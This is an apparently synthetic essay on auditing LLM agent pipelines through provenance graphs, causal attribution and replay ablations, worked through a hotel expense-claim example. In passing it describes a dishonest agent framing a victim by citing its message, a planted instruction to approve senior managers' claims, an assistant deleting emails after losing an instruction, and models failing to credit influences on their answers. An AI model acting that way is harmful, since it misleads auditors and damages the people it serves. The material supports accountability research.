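The third statement doesn't follow from the other two. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint for a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced the picture, yet the picture would not normally count as derived from that paint. Derivation requires use followed by generation, but the used thing must also have affected the new one in some way. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that it did.

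The people who wrote the standard had argued about this. Pinheiro da Silva (2011), in *How can one figure out the provenance of a given entity?*, described a process that uses A and B and generates C, where C is derived from A. He asked what the records of use and generation add to understanding C when something is wrong with it. Graham Klyne, another participant, thought that someone has to assert a derivation because it can't be inferred in general, though he allowed that rules might work for specific, known processes. In the hotel pipeline, o2 is such a process because its code shows which field of the claim it extracts, but nobody can write a rule like that for a model call.

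The final standard reflects this view. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) gives the inferences that software may draw from PROV statements. If a derivation names the activity behind it, software may infer that the activity used the source and generated the result, but it may not infer a derivation from a use and a generation. Nor may it infer one derivation from a chain of others, so if t4 was derived from t3 and t7 from t4, it doesn't follow that t7 was derived from t3. For example, the answer might keep only the part of the draft that deals with the nightly limit.

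PROV can record that one activity informed another, meaning that the second used something from the first. De Nies shows that a record can contain a chain of such links that information could not have followed. Suppose an agent sends a summary to a report-writing program in the morning and looks up the staff file in the afternoon. If the record treats the agent's whole day as a single activity, it shows that the lookup informed the agent and the agent informed the report, even though the report was finished before the lookup began. An auditor can avoid wrongly concluding that the lookup influenced the report by recording each call as a separate activity, or by checking times along the path.

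PROV's relation wasInfluencedBy can also mislead, because software may infer it from a record of use alone. If the drafting call used the staff file, then in PROV's terms the call "was influenced by" the file, even if a different file would neither have changed the draft nor made a different draft more likely.

PROV can record a selection better than the nine-arrow graph can. An auditor could record that o7 used t4, t5 and t6 and generated the chosen draft t4′, and state that t4′ was derived from t4 alone. This separates the source of the text from everything that affected the choice. PROV also has a relation for an entity that triggers an activity without necessarily being one of its inputs. W3C's example is a driver who fills the tank after noticing that fuel is low. A search program that expands a proposal because of its high rating fits this pattern quite well.

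### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to cover AI agents. It represents each model call and each tool execution as an activity. A model call uses a prompt, a model and settings such as temperature, and generates a response. It links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it, and attributes the responses and tool outputs to the agent. Developers mark each tool in their code and call the model through a wrapper, and the software records the inputs and outputs while the system runs.

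The main example from Souza and colleagues is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of the printed part, sensors collect data, a physics model simulates the possible control settings, and another program scores them. An agent then uses GPT-4o to choose a setting. The agent's decision for one layer is an input to its decision for the next, and a print can have thousands of layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

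These queries help an engineer find the relevant part of a large record. If the choice for layer 2 looks strange, the engineer can trace that decision back to the tool execution behind it, then to the prompt and the response, then to the scores and eventually to the sensor data.

One query is meant to show how an agent's decision "influenced" later activities. The software follows records of use and generation from that decision to the last layer. But each decision is an input to the next, so every print has a path from layer 2 to every later layer, whether or not the choice at layer 2 mattered. The query therefore finds everything a bad decision could have affected. An engineer can use the result to choose which layers to inspect, but it does not show which layers the decision changed.

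The related paper *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) prints a record of one task in a chemistry workflow, listing what the task used and what it generated. The output includes the energy of a chemical bond. The inputs include energies, molecular fragments and the name of the results folder. The task used the folder name, but it is hard to see how the name could have changed the bond energy, which makes it much like the unused paint.

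### Database lineage and program slicing

Database researchers faced the same problem before language-model pipelines existed. They call a record of where data came from its provenance or lineage. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds. Where-provenance gives the places in the source data from which a result was extracted, while why-provenance gives the source data that had some influence on the result's presence. For the figure of 180 euros in the hotel answer, where-provenance would point to the policy or the standing instructions. Why-provenance would have to cover more than the place the figure was copied from.

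Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, proposed a more exact criterion, under which part of an output depends on part of an input if changing that input may change that output. Their example is a query that averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction. One average comes out negative because the database lists a protein with a weight of −700. The average depends on the proteins' weights. It also depends on the identification codes that the query used to match proteins to reactions, because a different code could change which proteins are averaged, even though no code appears in the result. The average doesn't depend on the proteins' names, so anyone looking for the error can ignore them.

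Program slicing applies a similar idea to the lines of a program. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice as a reduced program that still produces the same values for chosen variables at a chosen line. A programmer who finds a wrong value can then search only the slice for the mistake. Weiser's treatment of branches is very close to selection influence. A program might read X, set Z to 1 if X is less than 1 and to 2 otherwise, and print Z. X determines what the program prints, even though it is never copied into Z. A method that follows only copied values would miss the branch, so Weiser adds any branch that can determine whether a line already in the slice runs. The selecting code o7 is a branch of this kind, which is a good reason to prefer the twelve-arrow graph.

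Neither method can guarantee a minimal answer. Weiser shows that finding the smallest possible slice would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it ever stops. No algorithm can do this. Cheney and colleagues prove that minimal dependency provenance is not computable either. Practical tools therefore include too much rather than too little. In one of Weiser's examples, a chain of dependencies leads from the first line of a short program to the number it prints. The first line can't affect that number, though, because its value gets far enough along the chain to matter only in runs that also set both parts of the final sum to constants.

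When a program calls outside code that the analyst can't read, Weiser assumes the worst case, which is that this code may read and change every outside variable. An auditor is in much the same position with a model call, because the record doesn't show which sentences of the prompt the model relied on. The safe assumption is that any input could have affected any part of the output, and this justifies drawing an arrow from every input of an operation to every output.

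### What a missing path can show

Recording too many dependencies has an advantage. Under the definition in *Provenance Traces* (2008), a dependency record is correct if it links each part of the input to all the parts of the output that may change when that part changes. So, in a correct record,

if x can affect y, there is a path from x to y

and therefore

if there is no path from x to y, x cannot affect y.

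A missing path in the record is evidence that there was no influence, but a path shows only that influence was possible. Even a record with an arrow from everything to everything would count as correct, although it would be useless.

In the hotel claim, there is no path from the refusal t5 to the approving draft t4, even in the twelve-arrow graph. If the record is complete, the auditor can conclude that o4 did not disregard the objection about the itemised receipt, because it never received it. There is a path from t3 to t7 through t4, but this shows only that the claimant's seniority might have affected the answer. Whether it did is a counterfactual question that needs other evidence.

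The conclusion about t5 is only as reliable as the record. The record must include every input of o4, including any conversation history and encrypted reasoning. It must also include selections. The nine-arrow graph has no path from t5 to t7, and an auditor who relied on that would wrongly conclude that the refusal had no bearing on the answer. The auditor could still correctly conclude from the graph that none of the refusal's wording reached o8 through the recorded connections.

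Information can also travel through a side channel, a route outside the recorded connections, such as a database, stored memory or shared folder. For example, two drafting calls might share a notes file. If o5 wrote its objection there and o4 read it, but neither action was logged, the graph would look the same as if the drafts were independent.

Even a perfect record tracks thoughts rather than facts, and the same fact can appear in several places. Suppose the company stops sending the staff file to the drafting calls. There is then no path from t3 to the answer, so the auditor can rule out any influence of the file. But if the claim form has a box for the claimant's job title, the drafting calls still receive the information that the claimant is a senior manager. To rule out the influence of seniority, the auditor has to look for it in every input that reached those calls, including inputs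 that don't count as thoughts.

### When every step reads the whole conversation

Missing paths are of little use in auditing an agent whose harness resends the whole conversation with each call, because there are hardly any. Each step receives the output of every earlier step, so a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, or 4,950 for a run of 100 steps. The volume of any thought is the number of thoughts before it. Two runs of the same length have the same graph, even if the agents did completely different things, such as repairing a program and deleting a mailbox.

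*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) combines the steps of a run and their dependencies in one graph, and grades each dependency by whether it was observed in the trace, declared through extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. The weakest assumption is "full history", under which each step used every earlier step. Zhao reports that dependencies inferred this way give no information beyond the size of the run, which is some evidence that a graph of these dependencies adds little.

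In GRADE, an observed link between two steps means that both accessed the same resource, such as a file or a database row. Zhao states that this doesn't prove that one step relied on the other. In one collection of customer-service-style database tasks, the trace didn't show which earlier read a change to the database was based on, so Zhao linked each change to every earlier read, which gives an upper bound on the actual dependencies.

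Zhao then tested whether observed dependencies help predict which runs fail, using six collections of agent runs in tool use, coding and web browsing. The baseline was a simple statistical model that used only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Adding four measures of the dependency graph, such as the length of its longest chain, improved predictions on three of the six collections. Zhao also altered the graphs, keeping each step's number of dependencies but changing which earlier steps it depended on. Measures from the altered graphs predicted failure about as well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average difference between the real and altered graphs was −0.0003.

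This result shows that better failure prediction doesn't prove the arrows are correct, but it has limits. Two of the four measures can't change under that kind of rewiring, so the test could detect only some of the possible differences, and Zhao warns against applying the result to other measures or methods. Predicting failure is also a different task from auditing. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent read a certain file before deleting it needs the correct arrow, even if correct arrows are no better than wrong ones at predicting failures in bulk.

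A dependency record can also mislead when the harness shortens a long conversation. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a publicly reported case in which an assistant deleted business emails after the harness condensed the conversation and lost the instruction not to delete anything. A record that treats the conversation as one thought would still show a path from the original conversation, through the condensed version, to the deletion, even though the condensed version lacked that instruction. *LMLineage* addresses this by tracing lineage between individual sentences. Without sentence-level tracing, an auditor who has both versions of the conversation can still compare them to see what was lost.

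Other researchers try to recover a sparser graph from the log afterwards. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) turns logs into graphs of tool calls and their inputs and outputs. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, combines links that follow from the format, such as the link between a tool request and its result, with links that a language model infers from the content. In *GraphTracer* (2025), an arrow means that an agent explicitly cited or relied on an earlier piece of information.

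Such graphs are much easier to read than 4,950 arrows, and they are probably a better guide to where an investigator should look first. But a missing arrow is weaker evidence in these graphs. It may mean only that the agent didn't mention a thought, whereas in a record of what the harness supplied it means that the thought was not available to the agent. If the staff file made o4 more generous but the draft discussed only the nightly limit, a graph based on citations would have no arrow from the file to the draft.

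## Being passed to a step and influencing it are different things

The harness passed the staff file t3 to the drafting call o4, which produced a draft that may or may not mention the file. An auditor can make four different claims about t3, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | True if | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness supplied t3 to o4 | t3 was in o4's input | Read the exact prompt |
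| t3 influenced t4 | t4, or its probability, would have differed had t3 been absent or different | Compare with runs where t3 was absent or different |
| t3 supports the approval | The content of t3 gives good reason to approve | Read t3, the claim and the policy |
| The model gave t3 as a reason | t4 names t3, or the model names it when asked | Read what the model wrote |

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. The policy lookup t1 supports the approval, and the draft probably cites it, but o4 might have written the same draft without it because the standing instructions also give the limit. If the harness cut off the page with the rule about itemised receipts, that page could support a refusal even though o4 never received it. The staff file could have made o4 more likely to approve without giving a reason for approval. A draft can also cite the lookup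 for a figure that the model took from its instructions. The exception is that the text of a thought can't influence a step unless the harness supplied that text or something made from it.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, show why the difference matters to an ordinary user. When a model gives the same answer the user suggested, the user has gained a second opinion if the model would have given that answer anyway, but has learned nothing if it did so only because of the suggestion. The reply may read the same in both cases, and users can't rely on the model to tell them which has happened. Nine of the eleven leading models tested credited the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

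### Five relations and their tests

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine relations for graphs of agent runs and a test for each, so that two people reading the same trace should draw the same graph. Five of them cover most of what an auditor of the hotel claim needs.

| Relation | Holds if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The harness supplied the thought to the step | o4 used t3 |
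| Depend-on | Without the thought, the step would have had different arguments or behaved differently in some other way | o4 depends on t3 if it drafts differently without the file |
| Trigger | An event or a thought caused the step to run at all | A failed lookup triggers a retry |
| Derive | The later content is a transformation of the earlier content | t4 copies "180 euros" from t1 |
| Support | The earlier content, taken as given, is reason enough to accept the later claim | t1 and t2 support "the rate is within the limit" |

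(The other four record which step produced a thought, which version replaced another, which thoughts conflict, and which have become unusable.)

A step can receive ten documents and depend on only one of them. Trigger means that an input caused a step to happen, while Depend-on means that the input affected how the step behaved. If an agent orders a fraud check because a receipt looks suspicious, the receipt triggered the check. If the agent always orders a fraud check and the receipt only changed what the check looked for, the check depends on the receipt.

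Derive and Support are easy to confuse because a good summary satisfies both. If o4 misread the limit as 280 euros, the figure would still derive from the policy, but the policy wouldn't support it. Support also requires a threshold for how much reason is enough. Wang and colleagues leave this to whoever runs the annotation, and warn that results won't be reproducible if nobody states the threshold.

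The entry for Derive in their scheme looks doubtful. They treat Derive as transitive, so if t4 derives from t1 and t7 from t4, then t7 derives from t1. They also say that Derive keeps its PROV meaning, but PROV doesn't allow that inference. Anyone combining records from the two schemes would have to decide which rule to apply.

### Why finer logging does not reveal dependence

Wang and colleagues also label each arrow with its origin. An arrow is instrumented if the harness emitted it during the run, inferred if a person or a model worked it out afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it.

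Use is always instrumented. A trigger can be instrumented when the harness starts a step in response to an event. If a programmer wrote the rule "retry after an error", that rule guarantees that the retry would not have happened without the error. If a model chose to act on something it had read, somebody has to infer the trigger. Support is either inferred by a reader who compares the two texts or declared, as when a draft cites a source. An arrow taken from a chain of thought is also declared, because the chain of thought is text the model wrote, not an observation of how it reached its answer.

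Dependence is always inferred, however detailed the log, because a log records only the run that took place and dependence concerns what would have happened in a different run. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) makes this point formally. It attaches a function to each step of a provenance graph so that the graph can be run as a program, then checks whether running it on the original inputs gives the original result. This test is too easy, because a graph that contains only the result, with no connection to any input, passes it. A more informative graph would also predict the result for other inputs, which requires the right functions.

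For o4, that function is the model itself. Even a recording of every number computed inside the model would cover only the prompt that included the staff file. Working out what a different prompt would have produced amounts to running the model again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one retrieved document and replays the agent from that step.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) relies more on what agents declare. The system divides responsibility for accidents among AI agents, machines and people. Each signed message lists the earlier messages it acts on, and Audita treats this list as the sender's admission of what caused the message. The signature proves who made the admission, but an agent can cite a message it ignored or leave out one that influenced it. However, before reporting a suspected cause, Audita replays the incident without it, which provides much better evidence than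 the citation.

### Influence without support, and a false memory

Wang and colleagues report that annotators disagree most often about two kinds of case. In one, a tool's output changes a decision without justifying it, as the staff file may do here. The auditor should record that o4 used t3, because the harness supplied it, and that o4 depends on t3 if removing the file changes the draft. The graph should include a Derive arrow only if t4 contains something made from the file, such as the words "senior manager". It should include a Support arrow only if a third party who reads both texts agrees that the file is a reason to approve. Often the auditor should record only Use and Depend-on.

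The other case is a false memory that causes an action. Suppose the pipeline keeps notes on past claims, and one of them is a false record that this claimant once submitted the same bill twice. A model call reads the note and orders a fraud check because of it. The auditor should record that the note triggered the check, even though the note is false.

It is less obvious whether the note also supports the check. Wang and colleagues remark that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, but they test for Support as if the content were true. By that test, a note about a duplicate bill is a good reason for a fraud check, while a note that the claimant had changed departments would not be, whether or not it was true. Two other relations record that the note is false. When the company discovers that the bills were for different trips, the auditor adds one arrow showing that the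 new evidence contradicts the note and another showing that the evidence invalidates any claim based on the note. The Trigger arrow stays, because the note is still the reason the check took place.

### The but-for test and where it breaks down

Courts use a but-for test of causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. To apply it to the staff file, an auditor would remove the file, keep everything else the same and see whether o4 still approves. Chance complicates this, so suppose for now that each step always gives the same output for the same input.

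Even then, the test fails for the travel limit. Suppose o4 approves a claim only if its inputs include a limit and the rate is within it. If the auditor removes t1, o4 still has the limit from its standing instructions and approves. If the auditor restores t1 and removes the limit from the instructions, o4 still has the limit from t1 and approves. An auditor who removed inputs one at a time would therefore conclude that the limit played no part in the decision, even though removing both copies would lead to a refusal.

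Pre-emption causes a similar failure. Suppose o5 had also written an approval, which scored 7. The code in o7 would still have forwarded t4, which scored 8. But if o4 had written no approval, o7 would have forwarded the one from o5, and the employee would have received the same decision. So t4 fails the but-for test, although o8 wrote the answer from it and never received o5's draft. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example from philosophy with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise.

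### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause for such cases, and Halpern later revised it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls his revision the simplest of the three versions to state.

The definition needs a causal model M, which consists of variables and an equation for each one, showing how its value follows from the others. It also needs a context u, which fixes the background facts. The expression [Y ← y]φ means that φ would be true if someone set Y to y and let the equations determine the rest. Under the revised definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

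- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual run.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and X can stand for several variables. Under this definition, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred had the event been changed while certain other facts, W, stayed as they actually were. If W is empty and X is a single variable, this is the but-for test.

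The definition classifies the two approvals correctly. In the actual run, o7 did not forward the draft from o5. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that o4 had written no approval, no approval would have reached o8, so t4 is a cause of the answer. The approval from o5 is not a cause, because the answer does not depend on it whichever facts we hold fixed. The execution trace shows which draft o7 forwarded. An auditor who had only the two drafts and the answer could not distinguish this case from plain redundancy.

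For the travel limit, let L = 1 if the lookup result gives the limit, S = 1 if the standing instructions give it, and A = 1 if o4 approves. The equation is

A = L ∨ S

where ∨ means "or". Holding S at its actual value of 1 keeps A at 1 whatever happens to L, so L = 1 is not a cause by itself. Nor is S = 1. The cause is the pair, and each copy of the limit is only part of it.

Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, by contrast, L = 1 and S = 1 are each causes. That definition lets the analyst set other variables to values they did not have, subject to an extra condition that rules out cases like Billy's throw. L = 1 qualifies because the approval would have depended on the lookup if the instructions had contained no limit, and the same reasoning applies to S = 1. Halpern writes that parts of causes in his version play much the same role as causes in the original, and that he knows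 of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. For an audit, finding both copies matters more than choosing a definition.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If something is not a cause, its degree is 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1.

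If o4 approves only when its input contains a limit, each copy of the limit has a degree of 1/2, because the other copy would have to be removed before the approval depended on it. A third copy, for example on the claim form, would reduce each degree to 1/3. If o4 would approve with no limit in its input, all the degrees are 0. The degrees therefore depend on an assumption about how o4 behaves, which the auditor has to test. For the revised definition, Du and Chen use the formula 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the number held fixed. With both limits as the cause and nothing held fixed, this also gives each limit a degree of 1/2.

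These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Suppose the policy allowed assessors to waive the itemised receipt for senior managers, and o4 approved only because of that waiver. The approval would depend on both the waiver clause in t1 and the claimant's rank in t3. Removing either would lead to a refusal, so each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2. An auditor who started from a bare prompt and added each one separately would see no effect from either, because approval requires both.

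*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides credit between interacting steps using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a step over every order in which the steps could be added. Applied to thoughts, the Shapley value gives half the credit each to the waiver clause and the rank, neither of which is enough for approval alone. It also gives half each to the two copies of the limit, although either copy is enough alone. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 for both the clause and the rank, but 1/2 for each copy.

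Neither number measures fault. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a dishonest agent follows the rule "if the victim's message is present, do harm and cite it; otherwise behave". The victim's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In the hotel pipeline, a developer could plant an instruction to approve any claim from a senior manager. The staff database would then be a cause of every bad approval that followed, even though it returned the correct file each time. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that applied to it.

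### Influence does not always pass along a chain

An auditor who tests each arrow on a path separately can find influence at every one even though the start of the path did not influence the end. Suppose the staff file led o4 to address the claimant by job title. The file influenced the draft, and the draft influenced the decision, since a refusal in its place would have led to a refusal. But the decision would have been the same without the file, which changed only how the draft addressed the claimant.

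Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches its destination either way. Wang and colleagues accordingly don't treat Depend-on or Trigger as transitive in general. To find out whether seniority affected the decision, the auditor has to change the file and check whether the decision itself changes.

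The train example also shows that a verdict can depend on the choice of variables. If the model includes a variable for whether the train took the left-hand track, an analyst can hold it at its actual value, "no", and imagine that the engineer never flipped the switch. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern would exclude this result by adding a rule against abnormal situations, such as a train that fails to follow its switch. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), note that people disagree about causes even when they agree on the equations, and argue that a suitable choice of variables can accommodate the different views. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, hold that every claim about an actual cause is relative to a particular model. An audit finding should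 therefore identify the outcome it concerns, since the file may have influenced the wording of the answer but not the decision to pay.

### When the output is partly chance

The drafting calls o4 and o5 received identical inputs and reached opposite conclusions. So if an auditor removes the staff file, runs o4 once more and gets a refusal, the refusal may be due to chance. The auditor has to run o4 many times with and without the file and compare how often it refuses. Shah does this for whole agent runs by changing a step, repeatedly running the agent from that point and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

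Suppose o4 approves 70% of the time with the file and 55% without it, so the file raises the probability of approval by 15 percentage points. This describes a general tendency, like the statement that smoking causes lung cancer. Whether the file caused this particular approval is a separate question, as is whether smoking caused a particular person's cancer.

If o4 approves in 70% of runs with the file and 55% without it, the file could have been needed for anywhere from 21% to 64% of the approvals made with it. Out of 100 runs, 70 would approve with the file and 55 without it. If all 55 are among the 70, the other 15 approvals needed the file, or 21% of the 70. At the other extreme, all 30 runs that refuse with the file would have approved without it. Only 25 of the 55 are then among the 70, so 45 of the 70 approvals needed the file, or 64%. If the auditor can assume that the file never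 turns an approval into a refusal, the answer is 21%. Otherwise, more runs would make the two approval rates more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

A replay that reuses the original random draws can test for influence in an individual run. Software can choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The method in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) changes the prompt and generates the output again with the same random numbers. The result still depends on how the software draws tokens, since a different procedure with the same token probabilities could produce a different output in the replay. A company that calls a hosted model usually won't have the original random numbers.

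Zhou and colleagues take an answer that matches the supplied information and ask the model the same question four more times without that information. If at most one of the new answers matches, they count the information as influential. If three or four match, they count it as non-influential, and if two match, they leave the case out. This method is workable but can misclassify borderline cases. If the model would give the same answer half the time without the information, the information has a 31% chance of being counted as influential and the same chance of being counted as non-influential.

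Their definition is also narrower than the one used for the hotel claim. Information that raises the probability of an answer from 80% to 95% will usually count as non-influential. So will a suggestion that causes the model to give a different answer from the one suggested, because they look only for influence towards the suggested answer. An auditor concerned about seniority would want to know about both effects.

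### From "it was in the input" to "it shaped the answer"

People often move from a dependency record to a conclusion about influence without noticing the steps in between. For the staff file, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The harness placed the file in o4's input.
2. A model calculates its output from its whole input.
3. So the file influenced o4's draft.
4. The answer came from that draft.
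5. So the file shaped the answer.

A good trace can show that the file was in the input. The argument is appealing mostly because a model does, fairly literally, calculate its output from everything in its input. Removing one line from a prompt will usually change the probabilities of the next tokens at least slightly.

The file's presence in the input does not show how much it influenced the draft. If any change in probability counts as influence, however small, then nearly every input influences the draft, even a stray comma. An auditor wants to know whether the file made an approval appreciably more likely. It might not have, because its effect could be negligible or another input could contain the same information, as with the two copies of the limit.

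The final inference also fails, even if the file had a large effect on the draft, because the answer drawn from the draft may not have kept what the file changed. Some readers draw the stronger conclusion that the company *based* its decision on seniority. That requires evidence of what the model or the company treated as a reason, as well as evidence of influence.

If a dependency record is complete and includes the inputs to selections, it still gives an upper bound on influence through recorded text, as in the database method of Cheney and colleagues.

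The bound covers only influence from thoughts that some operation received. Wang and colleagues note that Use over-approximates Depend-on only where a step depends on an artifact, such as a document or a tool's output. A step can also depend on another step having happened. If the harness starts o6 only after o5 finishes, whether o6 runs depends on o5, even if no operation receives o5's output.

Leaving a thought out of a step's input can also affect the answer. The call that wrote the answer, o8, never received the refusal t5. If it had, it might have asked the employee for an itemised receipt. The record doesn't show this possible influence because it has no arrows for thoughts that weren't delivered. Du and Chen include some omissions in their model, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, but only where somebody had a duty to act. They also assume that agents influence one another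 only through recorded messages, and their method can fully clear an agent only if that is true.

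## Testing influence by changing a thought and running again

To find out whether the staff file influenced the hotel decision, an auditor needs additional runs of the pipeline, which replay produces. The auditor restores a recorded run to the point just before the step in question, changes one thought, and runs the rest of the pipeline several times. The auditor then compares the outcomes with those of unchanged reruns. A test that removes the thought altogether is called an ablation.

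### The test on the staff file

For the staff file t3, the test goes as follows:

1. Choose the outcome to measure, here whether the final answer approves the claim.
2. Restore the run to the moment before o4 and o5 start, with the recorded inputs, model version and settings.
3. Run the pipeline from there to the end 20 times without changing anything.
4. Remove t3 from the inputs of both drafting calls and run the pipeline another 20 times.
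5. Compare the two approval rates.

The recorded run can't replace the unchanged reruns, because it was a single random draw. The auditor has to remove the file from both drafting calls. If o5 still received it, o5 could write a generous draft and o7 might choose that one. The new drafts also have to be scored, since the old scores of 8 and 5 are for different texts.

Suppose the auditor runs this test on the original claim, then repeats it with a rate of 200 euros a night, which is 20 euros over the limit. (For the second test, the auditor raises the amount on the claim and the receipt to 600 euros and restarts from o2, which extracts the rate.) The invented results are:

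| Nightly rate | Approved with t3 | Approved without t3 | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 euros | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| 200 euros | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₁ is the approval rate with the file, p₀ is the rate without it, and n is the number of runs of each version. At 200 euros the square root is about 0.13, so the interval extends about 0.25 on either side of 0.45. The formula is crude for rates close to 0 or 1, and the interval for 180 euros is only a rough guide.

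At 200 euros the file clearly makes approval more likely. At 180 euros the pipeline approves nearly every claim without it, so the file can't raise the approval rate much. The result at 180 euros doesn't show that the file is harmless, because the interval includes effects of up to about 0.2. The result at 200 euros doesn't show that seniority caused the approval of the actual claim, but it does show that the pipeline often lets this senior manager exceed the limit. The company would probably want to know this, and an auditor who tested only the recorded claim would have missed it.

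### Removing, replacing and redrawing

The staff file contains more than a rank. It might also list a department or a record of past claims, and removing the file removes all of these. To test rank alone, the auditor could keep the file and change "senior manager" to "trainee". Other changes answer other questions:

| Change | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Remove t3 | Does it matter that the drafting calls receive the file? |
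| Change the rank in t3 | Does the claimant's rank matter? |
| Draw t4 again from the same inputs | How much did the decision depend on this particular draft? |
| Replace t4 with a corrected draft | Could a better draft have changed the decision? |
| Use a different model for o4 | Would another model have led to a different decision? |

Shah's replay software offers five similar operations: redraw an agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch models from some step onwards. Shah calls redrawing the null intervention because it changes only the random draw.

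When an auditor redraws an early step, every later step runs again too, and any of them may turn out differently by chance. Redrawing an unimportant step near the start may therefore change the outcome only because the decisive step, which comes later, also ran again. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the *latest* step at which redrawing still has an effect that chance can't easily explain. On a synthetic three-step system whose middle step was decisive by design, this rule picked the right step. With too few runs, however, the effect of the decisive step may not reach significance, and the rule will then select an earlier step. Alternatively, the auditor can hold the step at its recorded output in one set of reruns and redraw it in another. The later steps run afresh in both sets, so their randomness doesn't bias the comparison.

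An edit can also create an input that the pipeline would not normally receive. If the auditor deletes the file but leaves the heading "Staff file:" above an empty space, the model may treat the claim as incomplete and refuse it. The gap might then explain some of the 18 refusals at 200 euros. A third set of runs with an irrelevant file of the same length would help test this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend such length-matched placebos among their controls for editing an agent's history.

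They also describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An auditor who pastes an edited thought into a different part of the prompt is therefore testing the effect of its position as well as its content.

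Unnatural edits are a serious problem for the best-known claim in *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026). Khanzadeh had an agent based on GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps, replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning was "Reasoning Theater" and that the answers came from information already stored in the model.

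Khanzadeh also mentions another explanation. The agent wrote all the later steps after the edit, and it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. For example, one edit made the agent start from a denial that humans cause climate change. An agent that spots and corrects this is arguably using its reasoning. The test shows that a planted falsehood had little effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the original step had none. The difference between the domains still seems informative, since a model can recall a well-known fact without working it out but usually can't do that with a calculation.

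The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but discusses 30 audited runs. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases, and a rate of 92% requires at least 12. Those 30 runs therefore can't have produced the rates for all three domains.

A related 2025 study, *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, instead tests whether written reasoning makes it more likely that the evidence supports the final answer. It keeps the evidence fixed and compares agents that write out their reasoning with agents that give only an answer and with agents whose reasoning steps have been edited. For the hotel claim, a similar test could find that an edited draft led to the same approval with a worse justification, which counting approvals would not reveal.

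### Testing many thoughts

Each extra thought to test requires another set of runs. Testing the hotel pipeline's six thoughts before the answer, one at a time and in pairs, takes 6 single changes, 15 pairs and one unchanged version, or 440 runs at 20 runs each. For an agent with 100 earlier thoughts, the same plan takes 101,020 runs. Even then, 20 runs per version can detect only large effects. When approval rates are near one half, an auditor needs about 770 runs of each version to get an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points for the difference between two versions. And if the auditor tests 100 thoughts that have no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to have an effect.

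Pairs are worth the expense because single ablations miss redundancy, as with the two copies of the travel limit.

Random ablation is cheaper than testing every pair. The auditor removes a random selection of inputs in each run, often about half of them, and then fits a simple formula to the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied this to single model calls in *ContextCite* (2024). They split the text in a prompt into parts, such as sentences, and fit

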